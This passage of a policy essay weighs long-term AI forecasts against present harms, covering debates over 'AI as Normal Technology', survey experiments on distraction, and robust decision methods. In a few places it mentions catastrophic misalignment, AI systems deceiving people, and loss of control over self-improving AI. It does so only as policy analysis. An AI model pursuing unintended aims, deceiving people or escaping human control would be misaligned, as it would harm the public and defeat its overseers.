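### Restrictions that people can reasonably reject

The calculations so far treat the cost of a measure as a sum of money. Narayanan and Kapoor think this leaves out the main problem with acting on doubtful forecasts. In their view, a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts what others may do, unlike someone betting on a horse race, has to give them reasons, and a forecaster's estimate of 3% doesn't count as one. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

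Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on open models, which are AI models that anyone can download and modify. The ban would mainly burden the people and businesses that use these models, many of whom don't believe in the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor develop the point in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They report that California's AI safety bill united its opponents in 2024, and that many of the scholars among them opposed it because they believed the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

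This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant, but it has little to do with how far ahead someone is forecasting. A forecast that a model will help terrorists next year fails the test if the forecaster can't explain it, while a forecast of the number of pensioners in 2046 passes easily. The reason also doesn't apply to most measures that take a long time to prepare, such as training government experts or making power grids more secure, which cost taxpayers money but don't restrict anyone.

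It also doesn't clearly favour inaction. If a company builds something that has a small chance of killing its neighbours, the neighbours have a complaint too, since nobody asked them to accept the risk. They can reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would say, in line with a respectable tradition, that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. Safety regulators in other fields have often put the burden on the company instead. For example, a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

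In a critique of *AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures Project asked whether the paper could meet its own standard. The paper calls on governments to worry about AI entrenching discrimination, for example, and people disagree about that too. The objection has some force, but courts already recognise discrimination as a harm, and researchers can look for it in systems now in use. Reasonable people find that evidence harder to reject than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

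### Very small chances of very large losses

The probability needed to justify a measure is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If there is no limit on how large the loss can be, even a tiny probability can justify absurd measures. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs everything else. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived. On that view, the loss is so large that a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it could outweigh the benefits of any ordinary policy.

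Nobody can distinguish a probability of one in a trillion from one in a billion, or from zero. One can also easily imagine equally tiny chances that the same policy would cause extinction, and no evidence could settle which are larger. An official who took such numbers seriously would be swayed by whoever had the best imagination. This is a strong objection to any case for action that depends on tiny probabilities and unlimited stakes.

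The Pascal's wager objection is much weaker against estimates like 3% or 0.38%. People routinely insure against dangers less likely than 0.38%, and the stakes are large even without counting future generations. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe on that scale would justify drastic policies, such as halting AI development. That is why they want people to see that the 1% has no method behind it. When the probabilities are this large, the dispute is about whether to believe them rather than about Pascal's wager.

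Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to give a probability of their own, but they say in passing that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would comfortably call techno-optimist. This suggests they have a figure of around 0.015% in mind. At that probability, a measure that costs $1 is worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss of more than about $6,700. Some cheap precautions against extinction would easily meet that standard, but a costly ban with doubtful benefits might not.

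They also think some restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely. If only a few companies had powerful AI, for instance, one flaw could affect everything that depended on their models. If they are right that these restrictions raise the risk overall, a higher estimate of the risk doesn't strengthen the case for them. In the example, the measure always helped, and the only question was whether it helped enough. Officials who don't know whether a measure will help or harm need evidence about the measure more than a better forecast of the danger.

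### When the "if" disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought people were giving speculative technologies undeserved attention. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) found that ethicists writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement kept making the same mistake. They began by describing what would follow if some technology worked, then treated that consequence as demanding attention now, forgetting that the technology was only a remote possibility.

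Nordmann's starkest example concerns immortality. It is reasonable to say that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. A less dramatic example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and according to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected to treating this as a step towards machines that read thoughts. He argued that there was no trend to extend, because learning to pick letters by concentrating hard may have nothing to do with transmitting a thought.

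When a prediction depends on an "if", giving the "if" a probability helps people avoid forgetting it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds a certain technology in the next 20 years, and a 30% chance that it causes a disaster if they do. The probability of disaster is then 10% × 30% = 3%. Someone who forgets the "if" will plan for 30%, which is ten times too high, while refusing to discuss the technology until it exists means planning for 0%, which is too low.

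Nordmann accepts some concern for the distant future. He contrasts enhancement with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. Climate forecasts also don't depend on anyone inventing something new. Long-term forecasts can meet his standard, which is that someone has examined the "if".

Nordmann was less fair to Nick Bostrom. In 2006, Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of reversing the burden of proof, and compared his reasoning to that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists can't prove evolution absolutely. But in the passage Nordmann quotes, Bostrom asks only that people consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. That request looks sensible now that the experts on the Forecasting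 Research Institute's panel take the same possibility seriously, and an ethicist who took Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have had less time to prepare for it.

The same ethicist would have avoided some unnecessary work in another case. Nordmann also criticised calls to reorganise the economy for an age of abundance, which were based on the claim that molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years. Almost 20 years later, nobody has built the machines. It was hard to know in 2007 which of the two speculations deserved more attention, and a rule against speculation would have excluded both.

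The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists who avoided speculative scenarios would leave science without guidance and have to give up some of their most important work. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and thought people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, which won't always be the most likely or most current issue. An improbable outcome can be worth preparing for if it is severe enough.

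In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) replied that those who think it better to be prepared overlook opportunity costs, since time spent on one question can't be spent on another. They thought ethicists were busy with machines that might one day read minds and mostly neglected deep-brain stimulation, which doctors already used for Parkinson's disease and could alter a patient's mood and even personality.

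Opportunity costs fit into Roache's view, because anyone trying to do the most good has to count them, and they can change which option is best. Suppose that the best alternative use of the money in the earlier example would bring benefits worth 5. The measure would then have to save more than 5 in expectation, so with a loss of 1,000 the probability needed rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The experts would still choose the measure, but the superforecasters would choose the alternative. This is a better argument for putting near-term problems first than the one from reliability, because it compares what each use of the money would achieve. But the comparison has to be made case by case, and sometimes addressing a distant danger will achieve more.

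Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, later took a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear how much they know, but he considers it exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. An official can't act on this distinction alone, but she can apply his condition by asking whoever brings her a scenario how likely it is.

### The dispute over "speculative" risks

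*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, defines a risk as speculative if it may really be zero and research could tell us whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk by this definition. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements would show which. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, that risk isn't speculative, because the uncertainty is mostly about events that have not been decided yet and further research won't reveal much.

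They put catastrophic misalignment in the speculative category. This is the danger that an advanced AI system will pursue aims its developers and users did not intend, with disastrous results. They argue that this danger rests on assumptions that research could test. One is that companies would give a system great power before noticing that it misinterprets simple orders.

The AI Futures Project understood this as advice to neglect such risks, though it admits that the essay never says so explicitly. It first objects that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and a quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Hidden facts, such as whether China's leader already plans to invade Taiwan, could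 also settle part of the question. Someone who knew everything would give nuclear war and an AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0% or 100%.

This shows that the distinction is one of degree, but it can still be useful. Astronomers needed only weeks of observation to settle the question about the asteroid, while no amount of observation today would settle whether there will be a nuclear war by 2050. The important difference for an official is how much researchers can find out before she has to decide. Misalignment is somewhere between the two cases, because researchers can test whether present systems deceive people but can't yet test the systems that worry them most.

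The AI Futures Project also argues that using the distinction would be dangerous even if it were coherent. It compares the question to the debate over COVID-19 in early March 2020, as the economist Tyler Cowen described it at the time. Some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others thought that such disasters are rare and that the forecast relied on unproven assumptions. The project thinks that this second group and *AI as Normal Technology* make the same mistake of acting as if a danger were certainly absent because it is uncertain.

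The AI Futures Project is right that this is a mistake, but COVID-19 is a poor guide to long-term forecasting. The forecast looked only a few weeks or months ahead, cases were visibly doubling, and there had been many earlier pandemics. The example supports acting quickly on a clear short-term trend, which most strong skeptics would do anyway. It is also a single case, picked because the worriers were right. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the unfounded scare over Halley's Comet in 1910, and replies that it is only asking people to use the best tools they have for deciding under uncertainty. That is reasonable, but the COVID-19 example does little to show what decisions those tools would lead to about AI.

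The critique is also unfair to what the essay recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations that use probabilities of AI catastrophe, but they also want governments to fund research on the risks, build early warning systems and be ready to change course. Their own asteroid example supports this. Astronomers responded to a speculative risk by measuring the asteroid's path, because the question was important and they could answer it. Research is most likely to be worth the money when a risk is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

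The objection holds up better where policies conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject attempts to limit how many people have access to powerful AI. They cautiously recommend measures such as encouraging open models, and admit that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Here they give the speculative danger less weight than more familiar ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. The AI Futures Project points out that there is no precise model of the familiar dangers either. For example, nobody can say how likely AI is to erode social trust, yet the essay treats this as a serious concern. If a risk should be disqualified because it lacks a model, that applies to the familiar dangers as well as the speculative one.

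The remaining disagreement is about dangers that are not immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, but decline to look beyond it. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what industrial society would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity. They have given no date for the next stage, but the AI Futures Project guesses from this analogy that they expect it in 50 to 100 years. It argues that even if it is that far away, people should start preparing now for their children's sake. We now wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less, and used antibiotics more sparingly.

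These examples show that delay can be harmful, but in all of them people could describe the problem and understood the remedy fairly well. We also regret these delays in hindsight, and nobody keeps a list of the preparations that turned out to be useless. Someone in 1780 who wanted to prepare for the dangers of electricity would not have known what to do. The AI Futures Project accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, and so should count for less, but maintains that they should still count for something.

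Narayanan and Kapoor write that they see no need to look further ahead because they reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to react. If progress is gradual, people will be able to prepare for the next stage when they reach the one before it. This argument doesn't rely on the general principle that distant dangers matter less. In terms of the earlier calculation, they think r is high. If they are right, waiting is sensible even with a great deal at stake.

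In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both sides agreed about most of what would happen in the next few years. The three *AI 2027* signatories gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor said that if it were developed and deployed within a decade, their view would have failed. They added that if it came gradually, it would be too far in the future for anyone to reasonably foresee and plan for. But they also expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which is a bolder long-term prediction than most of those they criticise.

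Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis would be easier to rely on if there were a way to find out early that it was wrong. They name a possible sign in a passage that Asterisk reprints. They don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, but they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence that it has begun, though people were still directing the work. An official who plans to wait for a clearer sign still has to ask whether she would have enough time to build her safeguards after it appeared.

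## Whether long-term predictions draw AI policy away from present harms

Many critics of long-range thinking about AI object less to the predictions than to the attention they get. Legislators, journalists and donors have limited time, and the critics say that superintelligence takes up hours that would otherwise go to biased software, deepfakes and working conditions. Evidence could confirm or refute this causal claim, but people on both sides have mostly argued without any.

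### The charge and the reverse charge

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* responded in June with an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

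AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, made a fuller version of the charge in September 2025. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". They take long-term risks seriously but object to how much of the debate is about AGI.

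They think AGI attracts attention for three reasons. People who assume it is coming ask how to align it with human values, and stop asking whether anyone should build it or who should decide. People who multiply a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future lives get an expected loss far greater than the harm from any present injustice. Extinction also looks politically neutral because everybody is against it. A politician can promise to prevent it without taking sides, whereas dealing with discrimination or working conditions means choosing between interests.

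The point about neutrality is the most convincing, because it explains why a politician might prefer the distant topic even without believing the forecasts. The point about multiplication applies only to people who count all future generations, and many people's worry about extinction doesn't depend on that. Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. But some of the people most worried about extinction want governments to hold back superintelligence until 2040, which would be very inconvenient for the companies.

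Loi and colleagues think the two kinds of concern will stay at odds as long as one side calculates in this way. But they also describe how present human rights violations could lead to a distant catastrophe by weakening democracies, which then fail to cooperate and so can't deal with a threat to everyone. If that is plausible, even someone who cares only about the distant future has a reason to work on human rights today.

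The opposite criticism is that dismissing distant dangers leaves governments unprepared for them. The philosopher Price accuses Nature's editors of forgetting the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of AI destroying humanity. Anyone dismissing the danger would have to be extremely sure, and he doubts that the editors had the expertise for that.

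Price's rule shows that the danger deserves consideration, but not how much. A legislator could accept the rule and still spend most of her time on harms that are certain. Price wants people to work on both, and calls the recent polarisation "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

There is good evidence that governments are unprepared. A UN scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI was outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In November, Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But this doesn't show that attention to present harms is to blame. Governments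 have been slow to deal with present harms too, and slow legislatures could explain both failures.

### What the survey experiments found

The best test of the distraction claim so far is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

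One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

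The warnings had some effect. In February and June, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
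|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June 95% interval, roughly −0.2 to +0.4, makes a fall of that size unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

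That last comparison is weaker evidence about the long term than it seems, because the question covered only the next ten years. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 should have given it a low rating.

The experiments also can't show how long-term predictions affect a legislature's agenda. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on deepfakes. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes cautiously said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

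If anything, the public seems hard to interest in extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. They write that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation.

Lawmakers may react differently from the public. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who has taken part in policy discussions, writes that the existential risk movement has been "much more persuasive to lawmakers and journalists" than skeptics. Salvaggio thinks this is because decades of science fiction prepared people for the idea and campaigners chose a vocabulary of "safety" and "responsibility" that nobody finds partisan. This is one person's experience, but surveys of the public can't refute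 it, because the claim is about a few thousand people with unusual influence.

### Legislative time, money and news coverage

Attention to AI has grown so quickly that it is hard to tell whether long-term predictions distract from present harms. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours on AI one year, 10 of them on existential risk, and 300 hours the next year, 90 of them on existential risk. The share of time spent on present harms has fallen from 90% to 70%, but the number of hours has risen from 90 to 210. A critic could cite the smaller share as evidence of distraction, and a defender could cite the additional hours as evidence against it. Neither would know how many hours present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

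The real growth has been much larger than in this example. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. With growth like that, concern about one danger of AI may take time from subjects unrelated to AI, and may even create time for AI's other dangers. Fisher and Severini recount that in June 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, presented his proposed steps towards global AI governance as a response to the extinction statement.

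Governments continued to address present harms after the statement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the testing of powerful models. But an international summit Britain held at Bletchley Park days later concentrated on extreme risks. The organisers said existing international and domestic processes were better suited to problems such as bias. This division of labour is sensible if those processes work, but it meant that heads of government gave their time to the extreme risks.

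Legislators who have heard the claim that long-term predictions distract from present harms can evidently act on it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee still thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, partly because nobody had early-warning indicators for them.

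Loi and colleagues offer evidence of influence in Washington. Open Philanthropy, which has put large sums into AI safety, paid for a fellowship that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. In 2023, Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access, but not that the access displaced other issues. Only one of the nine forums was about guarding against extreme risks, while others dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright.

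Their evidence on money has the same gap. They report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but that money was diverted only if some of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Some groups that do such work have raised more since 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. But ChatGPT had made donors more interested in AI in general, and the League might have received even more without the extinction warnings.

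Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their remark that alarmist news coverage of AI often discusses existential themes. This shows what alarmist articles are about, but not which articles editors would have printed instead.

There is no good evidence that distant dangers have taken much attention from present ones, but no good evidence rules this out either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also calls the matter contested. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible, and concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

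Researchers could begin to test the distraction claim by classifying committee hearings, bills and grants by subject. They could then compare countries where a prominent warning about extinction reached the legislature with similar countries where none did. If the claim is right, work on present harms should have grown more slowly in the countries where a warning reached the legislature.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

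Any such count would need a rule for sorting issues into near-term and long-term, and the usual one is inconsistent. Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) found that researchers use these terms for at least four things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. Writers often switch between them. One guide defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that need much more advanced AI.

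The four don't always go together, as some rough examples show:

| Issue | AI required | When effects arrive | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's | Now | High | Moderate |
| Slow loss of privacy as norms change | Today's | Over decades | Low | Large |
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Today's or slightly better | Within a few years | Medium | Large |
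| Loss of control over self-improving AI | Much more advanced | Disputed | Low | Extreme |

Only biased hiring software is "near-term" in every sense. The loss of privacy is easy to overlook because it involves familiar technology but has distant effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that the split between near-term and long-term has led researchers to neglect such issues, including injustices that current algorithms could make permanent, along with the effects that AI will have in five to ten years.

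Short-term and long-term problems are hard to separate, even in careful surveys. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 governance documents, sorted them by whether they addressed short-term problems, long-term problems or both, and gave existential risks as an example under "long-term" and again under "both".

The split also hides what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey to argue that experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and so did not consider it a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for worrying had never assumed that superintelligence was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng explicitly questioned whether such work could be useful yet when he compared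 worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Other disagreements are moral. A person who thinks we owe most to the worst off will probably work on AI and global poverty whatever she believes about timing, so neither forecasts nor a better record of past forecasts will change her priorities much.

Since 2020, shorter timelines have made the labels even less useful. If the boundary is ten years, AGI is a medium-term issue by the median dates of the three *AI 2027* signatories, but a long-term one by the median date of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The rule of dealing with nearer dangers first was supposed to let a minister avoid judgements of this kind, but she has to decide whose forecast to believe before she can apply it to AGI.

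A strong skeptic could reply that a policymaker should leave out any issue whose date is so uncertain. But sorting issues by certainty repeats the argument that long-term predictions are unreliable. She should also apply the test evenly, which would mean leaving out the irreversible loss of privacy, because nobody can say when, or whether, it will happen.

### Can belief in AGI bring it about?

Attention to AGI could do worse than distract from present harms. Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AGI is inevitable reinforces itself, because states and companies that hold it will do anything to be first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because "enough powerful competitors" came to believe that it was. The idea goes back to Vinge, who by 1993 had added the desire for competitive advantage to his reasons for expecting the singularity. Fisher and Severini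 hope that people who understand how hard it is to be confident about AGI will see that they have some choice over how it develops.

Belief clearly matters to investment, but moderate doubt may not slow a race much. Suppose that a company can spend $100 billion on trying to build AGI first, that the winner gains $2 trillion, and that the company has a one-in-four chance of winning if AGI is achievable. If it gives AGI a probability p of being achievable, its expected gain is

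p × 0.25 × $2,000 billion = p × $500 billion

The investment is worth making if p is above 20%, so an executive whose estimate fell from 100% to 30% would still join the race. Fisher and Severini's weak transformationalists, who think AGI is only probable, therefore have nearly as much reason to race as the strong ones. Companies also earn money from less advanced AI along the way, so they have a reason to keep building even if they doubt that AGI is possible.

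The effect of a prediction on policy also depends on whether people believe the outcome can be prevented. Someone who thinks AGI will come whatever anyone does has little reason to try to stop it. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects superintelligence soon only if governments fail to act, so it asks them to act. A forecast like this can lead people to prevent what it predicts, as a flood warning does when people raise the river bank in time.

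Disbelief can shape outcomes too. If investors stopped believing in AGI and withdrew their money, progress would slow and the skeptics would seem to have been right. It would be more worrying if officials disbelieved in AGI while companies did not, because the companies would keep racing with less supervision from the people who could restrain them.

Salvaggio raises a different danger, that talk of approaching superintelligence makes people trust present systems too much. An official who hears that AI will surpass humans in six to ten years may conclude that it is already good enough to judge benefit claims. This fear is reasonable whether or not the forecast is correct. But in October 2025 Salvaggio described the technology as fragile and "hopelessly stupid", which looks much too dismissive after AI's mathematical proofs of 2026. Officials can also make bad decisions by underestimating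 AI.

Fisher and Severini propose that governments consult a wider range of experts, including more political theorists and more philosophers of history, science, technology and knowledge. They think the main disagreements are about how history works. They blame academics as well as the technology industry. In their view, scholars dismissed questions about the very long run, especially when outsiders asked them, so the debate went on without the discipline of academic argument and publication.

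Such experts could help expose assumptions, like those made in fitting a curve to all of history, but there is less reason to expect them to predict better. Boden and Searle were distinguished philosophers, and their arguments were a poor guide to what machines would soon be able to do. AlgorithmWatch wants citizens and affected communities to take part. The justification for this is different, because people should have a say in decisions about their lives even if they are no better at forecasting.

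### The British and UN calls of November 2026

Two recent initiatives show that the old division between long-term predictions and present harms now poorly describes what governments do. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on safety when it chairs the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

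This is tomorrow's doomsday in Nature's terms, but Burnham treated it as urgent. In the same appearance he discussed a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The attack's speed and nature suggested to him that the attackers had used AI tools. The government's immediate measures are a cybersecurity bill and a review of every department's defences, which both deal with that kind of attack. Its recent budget put £500 million towards cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't break down the sum, so we can't tell from it which danger is getting more of the money.

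A week earlier, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres had asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Participants asked for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed shared pools of computer chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

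The next day Guterres spoke to the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he repeated his call for common baselines for the most advanced AI, but he mostly described present dangers, such as algorithms that help choose targets in war and falsehoods that undermine trust in institutions. He also warned against connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons, which would require no great advance in technology and could kill more people than any of the other dangers he described.

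Both leaders addressed present harms as well as the dangers of much more advanced AI, and both set deadlines of about a year. This is evidence against the strongest version of the distraction claim, that talk of losing control pushes everything else off the agenda. It doesn't show that the balance is right, and a leader giving a speech can mention a problem that no official has time to work on.

Neither leader put a date on the loss of control, but they spoke of it as something governments must prepare for now. As reported, their proposals included much less about the slow effects of today's AI that Prunkl and Whittlestone thought people were neglecting, such as changing norms of privacy or inequalities that become permanent. If any AI issue is getting too little attention because it is long-term, it is probably one of these.

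## AI policies that can be justified without agreement about the long term

Like Burnham and Guterres, officials can defend many AI policies without settling when people might lose control of AI. Some policies work acceptably well whether AI progress is fast or slow, some produce evidence that could narrow the disagreement, and some take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of ability. All still depend on some prediction, though usually one that is shorter-term or weaker than a predicted date for AGI.

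### Searching for a policy's failures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a method developed at the RAND Corporation for choosing policies under deep uncertainty. In the book, uncertainty is deep when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good each outcome would be. People disagree about all three in the case of AI.

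Instead of asking what the future will bring, Lempert and colleagues ask which actions today would turn out reasonably well in many different futures. The method works roughly like this:

1. List the actions available now, the uncertain factors that nobody controls, the ways these might interact, and the standards by which different people would judge the results.
2. Have a computer combine them into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one possible future with one policy.
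3. Score each policy in each future by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done in that future.
4. Take the most promising policy and search for futures in which it does badly.
5. Revise the policy to cope with those futures, and search again.
6. When revision stops helping, describe the futures in which the policy still fails, and let the decision-makers judge whether to bet against them.

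A small example with invented numbers shows how this might work for AI. The figures are losses, with the regret in brackets:

| Policy | Progress stalls | Gradual progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 20 (12) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Build defences | 2 (2) | 8 (0) | 70 (30) | 30 |
| Restrict AI now | 30 (30) | 25 (17) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Build defences, and restrict AI if a warning sign appears | 3 (3) | 9 (1) | 45 (5) | 5 |

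The last policy does nearly as well as the best one in each of the three futures, though it is never the best. Lempert and colleagues found that robust policies are often adaptive in this way.

Only the last step of the analysis uses probabilities. If stalled and gradual progress are equally likely, restricting AI now has a lower average loss than the adaptive policy only when the chance of rapid progress is above about 81%. An official can use this result without a precise forecast, because she only has to judge whether the chance is above that threshold. People who put it at 5% and 60% can agree that it isn't.

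Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. Every policy that fixed its course in advance failed in some futures. Ten-year environmental targets that governments pursued by adjusting their policies every year did better, and they did better still when governments could relax the targets if they became too expensive. The researchers then asked RAND colleagues for surprises that might make this policy fail. Their suggestions included a sudden advance in technology, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing we would recognise.

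The policy performed fairly well. In a test that allowed for the leap in technology, its regret exceeded 2% in 61 of 2,264 futures, and the best alternative in those 61 had less demanding targets. Lempert and colleagues chose the futures for variety, not likelihood, so this doesn't mean the policy had a 2.7% chance of failing. They also used a very simple model of the world and offered the result as a demonstration, not as advice.

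The method still requires a judgement about which futures are possible. Lempert and colleagues considered using a more detailed model of the world economy but rejected it because it assumed that markets would keep working throughout the century. The model couldn't produce a social collapse, so nobody could use it to test whether a policy would prevent one. Similarly, in the AI example, someone who considers rapid progress impossible would delete that column, and simply building defences would then have the smallest regret. Searle might delete it and Kurzweil certainly wouldn't, so they could both follow the method correctly and choose different policies.

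### Defences that help in any future

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts this with "the false comfort of prediction".

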